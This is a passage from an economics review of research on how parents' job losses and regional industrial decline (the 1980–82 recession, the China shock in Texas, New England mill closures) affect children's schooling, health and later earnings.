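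Even the two Canadian estimates are hard to reconcile. Uguccioni found that a parent's unemployment when a child was 6 or 7 lowered the child's earnings in their early thirties by about 6 percent, with smaller losses for children who were older at the time. The closure study found a larger loss, 9 percent, for boys in their early teens, though selection could have inflated that estimate.

### Money, savings and stress

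Bingley and colleagues think that infants suffer most because their parents have the fewest assets. Among the Danish families, the typical household with an infant owned assets worth about $150,000, roughly half as much as the typical household with an adolescent. Danish families cope with job loss mainly by drawing on their assets, but a young couple with few savings has to cut spending instead, even if its income falls by less.

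A parent's job loss during a child's infancy lowered mathematics marks by 0.07 SD in families with below-median income and had almost no effect in families above the median. Marks fell by 0.06 SD when the main earner lost the job, but there was no detectable effect when the other parent did. The researchers also used each family's characteristics to predict how much income it would lose. Among families with few assets and the largest predicted losses, marks fell by 0.1 SD, and by 0.2 SD if the family didn't own its home. Both groups are fairly small, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

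Lost income alone doesn't easily explain the average effect, though. Each loss of 10,000 kroner a year, about $1,500, was associated with a drop of 0.006 SD in the marks of children exposed as infants. The average Danish family in the study lost about 20,000 kroner in the year after the closure, and families with infants lost less. At that rate, lost income would account for a drop of about 0.01 SD, but the study found a drop of 0.04 SD. Either something besides income hurt these children, or a single year's income is a poor measure of what their families had to go without.

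Bingley and colleagues also looked for other causes. The effects were no larger where childcare was scarce, though small children there probably spent more time at home with an unemployed parent. Neither parental separation nor sickness benefits made a clear difference. Infants fared worse in families where the researchers predicted the longest unemployment, but the predictions for the top and bottom thirds of families differed by only about 16 days a year, too little to show much about the role of time at home or stress. The registers contained no direct measure of the parents' mental health.

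In Norway, by contrast, Carneiro and colleagues found that it made no difference to the children whether the main earner or the other parent lost the job. Mothers' job losses did more harm than fathers', although fathers usually earned more. Parents' pay stayed low for years, so families displaced when their children were small lost far more income over the whole of childhood than those displaced when the children were teenagers. Yet the teenagers' grades suffered most. These findings are evidence against lost income as the main cause of the harm in Norway.

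The Norwegian team suspects stress instead. Health surveys showed more sleeplessness and nervousness among displaced mothers but not among displaced fathers, and the mothers' symptoms had faded five to seven years later. Short-lived stress would hurt grades most if it came just before they were given, which fits the pattern. But the surveys covered only people in their early forties, and too few of them to compare mothers of teenagers with mothers of small children, so nobody has tested whether a mother's stress explains why the child's age matters. The team also did not divide families by their savings, so the Danish explanation remains untested in Norway.

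The Canadian results fit the income explanation better, but only in part. Uguccioni attributes 30 to 50 percent of the children's losses to their parents' lower income and another 4 percent to moves to neighborhoods where adults had less education. Divorce seemed to contribute little. A rough calculation gives a similar share for income. Children exposed at age 2 or 3 lost 3.7 ranks, and by the time they were in their late teens, their parents were about 9 ranks below the comparison children's parents. Given the Canadian rank–rank slope of 0.21, a gap that size predicts a loss of about 2 ranks for the children, a little over half the total, though the slope probably overstates the effect of income alone.

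A child who is 2 when a parent loses a job also lives with the consequences for longer than one who is 15. In Canada, Somani found that households still earned about $7,000 a year less ten years after a layoff than they otherwise would have. Younger children could therefore look more sensitive to a layoff only because they spent more years with less money. Uguccioni concludes that timing matters more than length of exposure, because a given loss of parental earnings did more harm to younger children. Longer exposure is also an unlikely explanation in Denmark, where displaced parents of infants recovered faster, so the income their families had lost by the time the child was 16 was not much greater than for families with older children.

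Evidence on income changes in general gives less support to the idea that children are especially sensitive at a certain age. Carneiro, Salvanes and Tominey (2024) used Norwegian registers to separate temporary changes in household income from permanent ones, and found that, for the most part, neither mattered more at some ages than at others. Temporary changes had somewhat larger effects on college enrollment and obesity if they came early, and permanent ones had larger effects on high school graduation if they came late, but these exceptions were small. If Norwegian children respond to money in much the same way at any age, then some other aspect of a parent's job loss must explain why it does more harm there in adolescence. The result is less informative about Denmark, where the harm was concentrated in families with few assets, because an average across all families could hide a strong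 effect on a vulnerable minority.

### Different parents and different job losses

The parents in these studies differed. Parents in the main Norwegian sample were mostly from the middle and top of the income distribution, and the harm was greatest among children of parents with more than a high school education. The researchers suggest that such parents may be less used to setbacks, and that benefits replace less of their pay. In Denmark, the harm to infants was concentrated in the poorer half of families. If lack of money does the most damage in poor families with small children, and stress does the most in better-off families with teenagers, both countries' results could be right. That would also explain why the identity of the main earner mattered in only one country. No study has yet tested this by comparing the same kinds of families in both countries.

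The Canadian data also don't record layoffs or closures, so Uguccioni counted a parent as unemployed after the first claim for unemployment insurance between 1987 and 1993. Seasonal workers in Canada often claimed these benefits every year, so for some children a first claim at age 2 marked the start of a parent's repeated spells without work, which could do more harm than a single closure followed by a new job. The short window also ties a child's age at the claim to the year of birth. Everyone exposed at age 2 was born in 1985, while those exposed in their late teens were mostly born in the early 1970s and entered a different job market. Some of the difference between younger and older children in Canada may therefore come from when they were born, not how old they were at the claim.

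## Children's health, family life and school progress after a layoff

School marks at 16 and earnings at 30 show how a child fared long after a parent's layoff. Surveys that follow the same families over time can show what happened in the first few years. Researchers can also use them to compare a child's health or schoolwork before and after the job loss. This method, which economists call a fixed-effects model, removes the effect of lasting differences between children, such as their ability or their parents' education. It gives misleading results if something else that affects the child changed at about the same time, for instance if a father lost his job because of an illness that also upset his daughter.

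### Falling behind at school

In the United States, a parent's job loss makes a child slightly more likely to repeat a grade. Stevens and Schaller (2011), in *Short-run effects of parental job loss on children's academic achievement*, followed children aged 5 to 19 for two to four years each between 1996 and 2006. Among the 2,170 children whose household head lost a job, the share who had ever repeated a grade rose from 6.8 percent at the first interview to 9.2 percent at the last. Among some 51,000 other children, it rose from 5.4 to 7.1 percent. The difference between the two increases is 0.7 percentage points. After adjustment for the children's ages and the date of the job loss, it is 0.8 points, which is about a 15 percent increase in the likelihood of repeating a grade. A comparison that ignored the children's earlier records gave 1.7 points, about twice as much, because the children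 whose household head lost a job were already more likely to have repeated a grade.

The timing supports the view that a parent's layoff can cause a child to repeat a grade. A child repeats a grade because of the previous year's work, so a layoff during the repeated year comes too late to be the reason. Stevens and Schaller found no clear effect of these later layoffs. But the margin of error around the main estimate is about as large as the estimate, and the data on grade repetition are poor. About 40 percent of the parents who said that their child had repeated a grade denied it when interviewers asked again a year or two later.

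Family income fell by about 10 percent after the job loss. Based on the usual relationship between income and grade repetition, a fall of that size would raise repetition by only 2 to 7 percent. A sudden loss may do more harm than a low income, or something other than lack of money may have harmed the children. In the published estimates, repetition rose by 1.0 percentage points among children whose parents had no more than a high school education and by 0.3 points among children of more educated parents, but the margins of error are too wide to show that the effects differed. An earlier abstract by Stevens and Schaller had reported that the effects were concentrated among children of the less educated parents.

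School marks are a more sensitive measure than grade repetition. *Parental Job Loss and Children's School Performance* (Rege, Telle and Votruba, 2007) covers 10,344 Norwegian pupils who finished compulsory school between 2003 and 2005. About a tenth had a father whose workplace closed in the two years after the middle of seventh grade. In municipalities with unemployment of 3 percent or more, these pupils' average marks were 0.16 SD lower, enough to move a typical pupil down about six places in a class of 100. Where unemployment was lower, the closures had no effect. The researchers had only one set of final marks per pupil, so they had to compare different children. When they compared only pupils at the same school whose fathers worked in the same industry, the estimate grew slightly, which suggests that bad schools and declining industries did not cause the lower marks. The published version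 (Rege, Telle and Votruba, 2011) also found that fathers' job loss lowered marks, but by an average of 0.06 SD, much less than the 2007 estimate for municipalities with higher unemployment alone.

Ruiz-Valenzuela (2020), in *Job loss at home*, surveyed parents at one school in the province of Barcelona and linked their answers to the marks of 178 pupils whose fathers all had work at the start of 2008. She had each pupil's marks for every year from 2008 to 2012, when Spanish unemployment rose to nearly 25 percent. Marks fell by 0.15 SD after a father lost his job, and by 0.24 SD when he stayed out of work for at least a school year. Pupils whose fathers would later lose their jobs had done as well as the others in 2008. Without the pupils' earlier marks, the 0.15 SD estimate would have been 0.25 SD, another sign of how much selection can add.

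The exact figures are uncertain because the study covers only 35 affected families, all from one school. About half of the school's parents answered the survey. When Ruiz-Valenzuela included pupils who joined the school after 2008, the estimate shrank to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. She expected it to shrink, because some of those pupils' marks may have fallen before her records of them began.

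The harm in Spain came mainly from long unemployment, and in Norway it appeared only where jobs were harder to find, so a parent's chances of finding new work seem to matter. In the United States, however, Stevens and Schaller found that job loss had no larger effect in states with high unemployment, though a state average can hide large differences between towns.

### Birth weight and illness

A job loss can affect a child who is not yet born. Lindo (2010), in *Parental Job Loss and Infant Health*, compared American children born after their mother's husband or partner lost his job with siblings born before. Those born after the job loss weighed 4.5 percent less at birth, a difference of about 5 ounces (140 grams). Smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight by about 7 ounces, according to research Lindo cites. Children born in the year of the job loss were also lighter. Most of them were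 conceived before the loss, which makes it less likely that the result reflects a change in which couples chose to have children.

However, the estimate depends on only 237 children in the sample who were born before a job loss, and they were unusually heavy at birth, averaging 129 ounces. Children born after a job loss averaged 122 ounces, which is still more than the 120 ounces in families that never had one. Some of the apparent drop could therefore be chance. Lindo also couldn't establish whether more babies fell below 2,500 grams, the medical threshold for low birth weight.

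Poorer nutrition is one possible cause, since families spent about 20 percent less on food in the year before the birth, though this figure too is imprecise. Less educated women tended to work more after their husbands lost their jobs, which made up for most of the lost income, and their babies' birth weights seemed to fall less. This suggests that the loss of income mattered more than the strain of working while pregnant.

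In Brazil, Cellini, Menezes and Foureaux Koppensteiner (2024) found that single mothers who lost their jobs during pregnancy made fewer prenatal visits and had lighter babies. Their babies were also more likely to need hospital care in their first year. In Sweden, by contrast, *Do Consequences of Parental Job Displacement for Infant Health Vary* (Baranowska-Rataj, Högberg and Voßemer, 2024) found no harm to health at birth, even in the regions with the highest unemployment. A single mother who loses her job usually loses the household's only wage, so the Brazilian result is probably weak evidence about two-earner couples.

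For older American children, the health effects of a parent's job loss depend on which parent loses the job. Schaller and Zerpa (2019), in *Short-Run Effects of Parental Job Loss on Child Health*, used a national survey of medical care and found that fathers' job losses harmed children's physical and mental health, particularly in families with low incomes and little education, while mothers' job losses did not. An earlier version of the paper, Schaller and Zerpa (2015), found more injuries and mental disorders among the children of disadvantaged fathers who lost their jobs. It also found fewer infections among the children of better-off mothers who lost theirs, perhaps because these children spent less time in daycare.

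Michigan Radio, reporting on the earlier version, said illness fell by 6 to 10 percent after a mother's job loss. After a father's job loss, children were 100 to 150 percent more likely to show signs of anxiety or depression. A relative increase that large can still mean few additional cases if the condition was rare. In a summary of a still earlier draft, *Public Insurance Covers Children When Parents Lose Their Jobs*, Schaller and Zerpa reported no significant effect on mental health across all 7,900 children with a displaced parent. Averaging across mothers' and fathers' job losses can hide opposite effects, but the figure for fathers is best read as evidence of harm, not as a reliable measure of its size.

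### Mental health in Brazil

Another weakness of the American data is that parents reported on their children's health. A depressed father may see problems in his son that he would otherwise overlook. *Economic Distress and Children's Mental Health* (Fontes, Mrejen and colleagues, 2022) uses better measures, from a study of 2,511 pupils at public schools in São Paulo and Porto Alegre who were aged 6 to 14 at the first interview in 2010–11. Psychiatrists read the parents' and children's answers and decided whether each child had a disorder.

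By the first interview after a parent's job loss, children's symptoms of anxiety and depression and of attention and conduct problems had each risen by about 0.17 SD compared with those of similar children whose parents kept their jobs. This effect is two to three times as large as the one Mari and Keizer found among young children in Ireland. The share of children with a diagnosed disorder rose by 7 percentage points, or 28 percent, mostly because of anxiety. The two groups' symptoms had followed the same course before the job losses.

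The study's organizers deliberately recruited many children with a family history of mental illness, who made up 62 percent of the sample. Symptoms rose among the other children too, but the increase in diagnoses came mainly from children whose relatives had anxiety or depression. The increase in diagnoses is therefore probably smaller among Brazilian children in general. Genetic risk scores made no clear difference, so Fontes and colleagues suspected that living with an anxious or depressed relative matters more than inherited risk.

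At the next follow-up, in 2018–19, the effects on symptoms and diagnoses were close to zero, so the children may have recovered. By then, fathers' incomes had recovered and the increase in abuse and neglect that followed the job loss had disappeared. But mothers' incomes and household assets were still lower, so if the children did recover, they did so before their family's finances had returned to normal.

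The other possibility is that the later estimate is too imprecise to detect a lasting effect. It covers only children whose parents lost jobs before the 2013–14 interviews, because nobody had yet followed the others for long enough. In Fontes and colleagues' estimates of effects on school attainment, the standard error, which measures statistical uncertainty, grew from 0.04 SD at the first interview after the job loss to 0.09 SD at the next. If the mental health estimates lost precision in the same way, a result of zero would be compatible with anything from an improvement of about 0.18 SD to a worsening of the same size, so the original 0.17 SD effect could have persisted.

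Recovery is still the more likely explanation, because the later estimates were near zero on several measures and the initial effects were similar for early and late job losses. But the study could easily have missed a smaller lasting effect. The interviews were three to five years apart, so even the first estimate mixes children whose parent had just lost a job with children whose parent had lost one years earlier. That estimate therefore cannot show how quickly symptoms appeared or faded.

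### Separation, maltreatment and time at home

In the American panel, a parent's job loss raised the chance of divorce or separation by 3 percentage points and the chance of moving to a new home by 8. Both could plausibly hurt a child's schoolwork, but the estimated effect on grade repetition barely changed when Stevens and Schaller controlled for them. Rege and colleagues likewise found almost the same drop in marks when they left out families that had divorced or moved. In Brazil, job loss had no clear effect on whether parents lived together.

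Inferring children's health from their parents' can be misleading. In Sweden, Mörk, Sjögren and Svaleryd (2019) found that workplace closures worsened parents' health and led to more separations, but did not harm the children's health. *Parental job loss and child human capital* (2019), a report on the Swedish data, covers more than 140,000 children of displaced parents, so a small sample is unlikely to explain why no harm to children was found. In Norway, *Job loss and psychological distress during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that symptoms of depression and anxiety rose much more among parents who lost work than among those who didn't. That study measured only the parents' symptoms, so on its own it is not evidence that their children became ill.

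The Brazilian findings on abuse and neglect are more direct. Children's exposure to them rose after a parent lost a job, according to both parents' and children's answers. Maltreatment could explain part of the increase in symptoms, since other research links the two. But the interviewers recorded both at the same visit, so the study can't show which came first. A child's behavior may also worsen for other reasons and provoke harsher treatment.

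Parents who are laid off don't necessarily spend their extra time at home with their children. Stevens and Schaller found no change in how often parents read to their children or ate dinner with them, though these counts don't measure how patient or distracted the parents were. The idea that mothers took over care from daycare centers is inferred from the drop in infections.

### Fathers' and mothers' job losses

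Several studies found more harm when fathers lost their jobs, but the pattern is not universal:

| Country and study | Outcome | Father's job loss | Mother's job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Schaller and Zerpa | Child health | Worse | No harm |
| Spain, Ruiz-Valenzuela | School marks | −0.15 SD | −0.07 SD, not significant |
| Norway, Rege and colleagues | Marks at about 16, weaker job markets | −0.16 SD | +0.11 SD, marginally significant |
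| Norway, Carneiro and colleagues | Marks at about 16 | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
| China, *Parental Unemployment and Child Health in China* (2016) | Child health | Worse | Better |

Fathers usually earn more than mothers, so families usually lose more money when the father is laid off. At the Barcelona school, 65 percent of fathers and 24 percent of mothers had been in the high-income category. In Norway, however, the drop in children's marks after a father's job loss hardly changed when Rege and colleagues adjusted for his later income, or when they looked only at fathers who were back in full-time work.

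Rege and colleagues suggested that men depend more on their jobs for their sense of identity, while women can more easily turn to other roles, such as helping with homework. Some research fits this account. Ruiz-Valenzuela cites a study in which job loss led to more spending on antidepressants and more hospital stays for mental illness among men but not among women. *Parental work and welfare trajectories and adolescent mental health disorders* cites a Finnish register study in which teenagers became more likely to buy psychiatric medication after a father's unemployment, but not after a mother's. These findings don't establish that the father's distress harmed the child. Rege and colleagues reached that explanation mainly by ruling out others, and they call it speculative.

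The Chinese study provides more evidence on how a parent's unemployment might affect children. Fathers' and mothers' unemployment had different effects on family income, the use of time, children's diets and mothers' blood pressure. Changes in both money and care could therefore have affected the children.

A general difference between men's and women's roles can't explain the Norwegian results, because the two studies reached opposite conclusions about the same marks. Carneiro and colleagues found distress among displaced mothers but not fathers, and Swedish grades fell slightly after mothers lost their jobs. Both findings also count against the role explanation.

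Chance accounts for some of the difference between the effects of mothers' and fathers' job losses. The Norwegian closure study included fewer mothers than fathers, so its estimate for mothers is less certain, and the published version describes the improvement in marks as not significant. In Spain, the margin of error for mothers runs from a drop of about 0.23 SD to a gain of 0.09 SD, so a mother's job loss could have done as much harm as a father's.

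### Whether children are born

Job loss can also affect whether couples have children. *Job loss and births* (Tyagi, Brini and Vignoli, 2026) followed Norwegian couples for three years after one partner lost a job in a plant closure between 2005 and 2014. Childless couples were less likely to have a child if the woman had lost her job, and couples with one child were less likely to have a second if the man had lost his.

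Lower income partly explained the shortfall in second births, which was largest after the 2008 financial crisis and among couples with fewer resources, but it did not explain the shortfall in first births. The researchers think a secure job helps couples feel ready for parenthood, but they inferred this from job and birth registers, which don't record how couples felt.

Some of these couples may only have postponed having a child, and three years is too short to tell. In Lindo's earlier study of American families, women were more likely to have a child immediately after a husband's job loss and less likely in later years. Overall, they had 0.10 fewer children per woman, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in his data.

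## Children in towns and regions that lost their industries

A plant closure in a thriving city leaves most neighbors employed and the local school running as before, but when a region loses its main industry, children can suffer even if their own parents keep their jobs. Comparisons of laid-off and retained parents in the same town miss this harm, so economists also study whether children from hard-hit counties or towns fared worse as adults than children from places that escaped the losses.

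Three studies of American regions found different effects on schooling and earnings. Children from counties hit hard by the 1980–82 recession completed fewer degrees and earned less. In Texas, children from counties that lost factory jobs to Chinese competition after 2000 completed more degrees and seem to have avoided most of the loss in earnings. Young people in New England's textile towns stayed in school longer when the mills closed in the 1920s but still earned less.

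### How the harm spreads through a region

Factory workers who lose their jobs spend less in local shops. They also compete with other residents for the work that remains, which pushes down wages. House prices fall, so homeowners have less wealth to draw on when a child starts college, and property taxes bring in less for schools. A teenager whose parents both kept their jobs may still be unable to find a first job.

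Smith (2024) studied how the China shock affected Texas in *Do Human Capital Adjustments Protect Youths from Structural Change?* The China shock was the rapid rise in imports from China from the 1990s on, which cut manufacturing jobs in particular areas. In the more exposed half of Texas, the share of people with a job fell by 3 percentage points compared with the less exposed half. Workers who had never attended college earned 8 percent less, and workers aged 15 to 24 earned 18 percent less. These averages include people who had never worked in a factory. The share of pupils poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school lunches rose by 8 percent.

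Smith reviews nationwide research that found the China shock also lowered house prices and public spending and increased fatal drug overdoses. Economists disagree about whether it cut jobs outside manufacturing, though it appears to have done so in Texas.

But with lower pay, young Texans also gave up less income by staying in school, and a degree became more valuable compared with going straight to work.

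### Fewer degrees after the 1980–82 recession

The recession of 1980–82 followed steep rises in interest rates and the price of oil. American unemployment climbed from 6.3 percent in January 1980 to 10.8 percent in November 1982. Manufacturing lost 881,000 jobs between 1978 and 1982, 546,000 of them in transportation equipment, primary metals such as steel, and wood products. Michigan, Ohio and Indiana suffered badly, as did the logging areas of the Pacific Northwest, while high oil prices helped Texas and Oklahoma. Earnings per resident fell by 10.4 percent from 1978 to 1982 in the harder-hit half of the country and barely changed in the other half.

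Stuart linked census surveys from 2000–2013 to Social Security records that gave each person's county of birth, which let him study about 23 million people born between 1950 and 1979. He measured how people who were children in 1979 differed from people born in the same county who were in their twenties that year, then compared this difference across hard-hit and lightly hit counties. He used only the part of each county's earnings decline that its mix of industries predicted.

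The estimates below show the effect of a 10 percent fall in a county's earnings per resident, roughly the gap between an average county and one hit harder than five out of six:

| Adult outcome | Ages 0–10 in 1979 | Ages 11–19 in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished high school or equivalent | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Attended college | −2.7 points, not significant | −1.4 points, not significant |
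| Four-year college degree | −4.7 points | −2.9 points |
| Earned income | −5% | −3% |
| Living in poverty | +1.6 points | +0.7 points, not significant |

The published version of Stuart's study puts the drop in degrees for the younger group at 15 percent. *Recessions and educational attainment* (2022), from the American Economic Association, reports a 13 percent increase in adult poverty. The recession's clearest effect was on completion of four-year degrees, which suggests that some of these children started college and never finished. It did not stop them from finishing high school.

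These losses are larger than those in a 2017 draft of Stuart's study, which put them at 9 percent of degrees and 3 percent of income. Most of the increase comes from a correction for children who had moved. Stuart knew where people were born but not where they lived in 1979. Some children born in a steel county had already left it, and counting them as exposed made the recession look less harmful than it was. Stuart estimated that when the severity of the recession differed by 10 percent between two birth counties, it differed by only 6.7 percent on average between the places where their children lived. Without the correction, the drop in degrees for the younger group is 3.2 points, and dividing by 0.67 gives the published 4.7.

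The correction uses moving rates for children born in later decades, because no suitable records existed for the children of 1979. Survey data suggest that these rates had hardly changed. Ordinary statistical uncertainty matters more than this substitution, since the true drop in degrees could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points.

Several checks support the view that the recession caused the losses. People aged 23 to 28 in 1979, most of whom had finished their education, were barely affected. Before the recession, infant mortality had followed the same course in hard-hit and lightly hit counties, so children in the hard-hit counties were probably not less healthy to begin with. Mothers who gave birth in those counties in 1977–79 may have had slightly less schooling than earlier mothers there. But the losses were similar for children born from 1966 on, so a change in who was having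 babies in the late 1970s can't explain them.

### A recession that did not end locally

The effects were so large partly because the hard-hit counties never caught up. Stuart found that a 10 percent fall in earnings during the recession left a county's typical family income 9 percent lower in 1990 than it would otherwise have been, 13 percent lower in 2000 and 23 percent lower in 2010. A child who was 5 when the recession began therefore spent the rest of childhood in a county that was falling further behind.

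Stuart also separated the fall in earnings during the recession from any further fall over the next ten years. Among children who were 10 or younger in 1979, a 10 percent fall in earnings during the recession lowered degree completion by 5.7 points, and another 10 percent fall between 1982 and 1992 lowered it by a further 5.1 points. If this is right, a local recovery in the 1980s could have prevented some of the harm.

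In the 2017 draft, the effect on degrees was largest, and almost constant, for children up to 13, and small for those aged 14 to 19. This suggests that the main problem wasn't parents being unable to pay tuition during the recession itself, which should have hurt teenagers close to college age most. Stuart concluded that the younger children either developed fewer skills or had parents who were still short of money when it was time for college. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

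Worse-funded schools seem a less likely cause. Property tax revenue fell quickly in the hard-hit counties, but money from other levels of government appears to have made up for it at first. By 1992, a 10 percent fall in earnings had reduced local government spending by about 12 percent, mostly through cuts to welfare and health. Stuart found no clear fall in education spending, though his estimates are too imprecise to rule out a cut of several percent.

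The size of the losses also suggests that layoffs of the children's own parents were only part of the cause. In Hilger's study of American fathers, a layoff lowered their children's college enrollment by about half a percentage point. At that rate, enrollment in a county would fall by only about half a point even if every father there lost his job. Among people aged 11 to 19 in 1979, the closest match to Hilger's sample, the recession reduced degree completion by almost 3 points. The comparison is rough because it compares enrollment with completed degrees, and Hilger studied a later period with more financial aid. Other layoff studies also found much larger effects than Hilger did, including a Canadian study, cited by Smith, in which a parent's layoff was associated with a 10-point drop in university enrollment.

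Stuart found that a 10 percent fall in county earnings cut degree completion by 5.9 percentage points among white people who were 10 or younger in 1979. Stuart found no clear effect for nonwhite children, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in degrees was similar for men and women.

Extrapolating from the county estimates to the whole country, Stuart calculates that the recession led to between 1.3 and 2.8 million fewer college graduates and cost $66 billion to $139 billion a year in earnings. These totals are much less certain than the county estimates because they depend on how earnings would have grown without the recession, and because comparing counties can't detect anything that helped or hurt children everywhere.

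### More college in Texas after the China shock

The China shock in Texas offers a test with a more precise starting date. Until 2000, Congress could vote each year to end the low American tariffs on Chinese goods, which would have raised them from an average of 4 percent to 37 percent. This risk discouraged companies from moving production to China. In October 2000, Congress passed a law making the low rates permanent. The change mattered most for products such as toys, which had faced a large possible increase, and much less for products such as processed food.

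Smith used this difference to sort Texas counties into a more exposed and a less exposed half. He adjusted for how much manufacturing each county had, so he was in effect comparing places with similar numbers of factory workers who made different things. He used state records to follow pupils from public school through college and into work, and compared those who started high school before and after the law passed. He assigned everyone to the county where they had lived before 2000, so later moves could not distort the results.

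The exposed counties had been growing faster than the others since about 1991. Smith assumed that existing trends would have continued without the law, and measured the effect of the shock as the departure from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that college enrollment in the exposed counties had been falling by 0.2 points a year relative to other counties, then stopped falling after 2000 for reasons unrelated to trade. Smith's method would count this as a gain of 0.2 points in the first year, 0.4 in the second and so on. When he assumed instead that the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel after 2000, the gains in enrollment and earnings shrank but did not disappear.

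| Outcome for pupils from more exposed counties | Effect |
|---|---|
| Graduated from high school | No clear effect |
| Industrial courses in high school | −22% |
| College-level courses taken while in high school | +0.5 courses |
| Enrolled in a Texas public college | +1.8 points (4%) |
| Enrolled in a four-year public university | +1.6 points (10%) |
| Enrolled in manufacturing programs at community colleges | −37% |
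| Bachelor's degree by age 25 | +1.1 points (8%) |

The pupils changed what they studied as well as how long they studied. They moved from industrial courses toward business in high school, and toward information technology, health and business at community college. Their eighth-grade mathematics scores may also have risen, by about 0.1 standard deviations, which would suggest that they were working harder. Smith found no sign that the extra students at Texas public colleges would otherwise have gone to private or out-of-state colleges, though for most of the period he could see enrollment only at the Texas public ones. Enrollment at private colleges hardly changed, and enrollment rose at expensive public universities as well as cheap ones.

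### How much of the lost pay did schooling prevent?

The most hopeful result is that people who had not yet started high school when the law passed avoided more than 90 percent of the shock's effect on earnings. Smith found that young workers from the more exposed counties who had finished their education before 2000 lost $1,248 a year over the next ten years, about 9 percent of their previous earnings. Between ages 26 and 30, the younger group earned $1,158 a year more than expected from the experience of slightly older people from the same counties, a gain equal to 93 percent of the $1,248 loss. At age 30 alone, the gain was $1,579, more than the entire loss.

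The gain in earnings is well supported, but extra degrees can account for only a small part of it. Even if a bachelor's degree raised pay at that age by $30,000 a year, an extra 1.1 graduates for every 100 young people would raise average pay by $330, less than a third of the gain. Choosing a better field of study may explain some of the rest, as Smith argues. The younger group may also have done better because they had never started a career in a declining factory, which would have helped them whatever they studied.

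The results for pupils from low-income families add to this doubt. These pupils were no more likely to go to college after the shock, probably because of the cost, yet at age 30 they earned $1,643 more. Smith credits their choice of fewer industrial courses and more college-level ones in high school, where both were free. That is plausible, but he did not measure how much those courses raised pay. The exposed pupils also did not all avoid factory work. At 30 they were more likely than expected to work in several industries, including manufacturing.

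Boys had more to lose than girls, because over a fifth of employed men in Texas worked in manufacturing in 1995. Boys also changed their plans more. Their enrollment in manufacturing and construction programs at community colleges fell by 44 percent, and they earned 9 percent more at age 30 than the earlier pattern predicted. Black and Hispanic students adapted about as well as others.

### More schooling but lower wages in New England

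Before the Texas pupils, children in New England had also responded to the loss of an industry by studying more. In 1920, textiles employed more than 15 percent of New England's workers. Over the next decade, mills in the southern states, where labor was cheaper and the cotton fields were closer, took much of the business. The mills in Manchester, New Hampshire, a town that a textile company had designed, had once employed more than 15,000 people, but all of the mills had closed by 1935.

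In *The Effect of Deindustrialization on Local Economies*, Choi (2023) tracked these closures through a trade directory that listed the region's mills and their machinery. Of the 224 mills that were large relative to their towns, 84 had closed by 1930. She matched the towns that lost a large mill with similar towns that didn't, and used linked census records to see how young people had fared by 1940. Within each town, she compared people who were young enough to change their schooling when the mill closed with people who were too old to do so.

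Young people in towns that lost a mill were more likely to complete eighth grade, the point at which New Englanders of the time most often chose between school and work. They were no more likely to attend or finish high school. Choi attributes the extra schooling to young people having less paid work to give up by staying in school. This explanation is consistent with other evidence. Mills employed many children, and in towns that depended heavily on textiles, fewer 14- to 18-year-olds worked or looked for work after the decline began.

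By 1940, however, these young people had lower wages. An additional year of schooling raised earnings by only about 4 percent at that time, according to research that Choi cites, compared with 6 to 15 percent in more recent decades. A weak local economy could easily cancel out such a small gain. If an extra year of school raised a young man's pay by 4 percent but the mill's closure lowered local wages by 10 percent, he would earn about 6 percent less than if neither had happened (1.04 × 0.90 ≈ 0.94). He would also have a year's less work experience. Without the extra schooling, though, he might have earned even less.

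The wages come from a single year, 1940, shortly after the Great Depression. A boy who was 14 when a mill closed in 1925 was 29 by then, about the same age as the Texans whose earnings Smith measured. Choi's results don't show whether the extra schooling raised these boys' wages later in their careers.

Younger children in New England seem to have lost schooling. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mill closures, shorter lives* (2025) describes research on boys born in the counties that the textile collapse hit hardest. They had less education and lower incomes as adults, and those who stayed in these areas died about 3.6 months earlier on average. Lifespans shortened most for boys whose families were poor or whose fathers couldn't read or worked in textiles. Babies couldn't respond to a mill's closure by staying in school, as teenagers could, and they grew up in poorer households. The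 comparison with Choi's results is suggestive at best, because one study compares counties and the other compares towns.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Recession of 1980–82 (Stuart) | Texas after 2000 (Smith) | New England in the 1920s (Choi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at the time | 0 to 19 | About 5 to 14 | Around the end of eighth grade |
| Effect on schooling | Fewer four-year degrees | More college enrollment and degrees | More completed eighth grade |
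| Effect on earnings, relative to older people from the same places | Lower | Higher | Lower |

All three studies compare young people with older people from the same places, so the choice of comparison group probably doesn't explain why the results differ in direction. The older groups had suffered too, so Stuart's finding of lower earnings means that children lost even more than people who were already working when the recession hit. Smith finds that children lost much less than the older group.

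Smith suggests that families see a recession as temporary but an industry's departure as lasting. Only a lasting change gives a teenager a strong reason to prepare for different work. The shift away from industrial courses in Texas shows that pupils there noticed the decline. But nobody measured what families in any of these places expected, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

Two findings count against it. First, Hershbein and Stuart's *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets After Recessions* examined every American recession between 1973 and 2009 and found that the areas that lost the most jobs had lower employment rates and earnings long afterward. Families in 1980 may not have expected this. The second finding is more telling. Further decline between 1982 and 1992 also reduced the number of college degrees completed by children in the worst-hit counties, even though people there had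 already seen years of decline.

The children's ages can't explain why degrees rose in Smith's study and fell in Stuart's. Smith's pupils ranged from kindergartners to children about to start high school, and Stuart found some of his largest losses at those same ages. Age might explain part of the difference in the size of the effects, because Smith's data include nobody younger than about 5 when the shock began. The New England findings on babies and teenagers also suggest that age matters, but no study has compared both groups with the same method.

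Smith points out that schooling paid much better in the 2000s than in 1940, and that young Texans had more kinds of work to choose from outside manufacturing. This is a reasonable explanation for why the extra schooling led to higher earnings in Texas and not in New England. The low return in 1940 has been measured, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for the difference. The explanation also doesn't account for the fall in degrees after 1980.

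**The cost of studying.** Choi notes that a four-year degree costs far more than staying in a free public school. A local collapse could therefore lead students to get more free schooling but less paid education. This fits the findings from New England and the 1980s, but in Texas enrollment grew fastest at four-year universities. Smith thinks more generous student aid in the 2000s may have helped, though he didn't test this. He found that low-income pupils did not enroll in greater numbers, which suggests that cost still kept some out.

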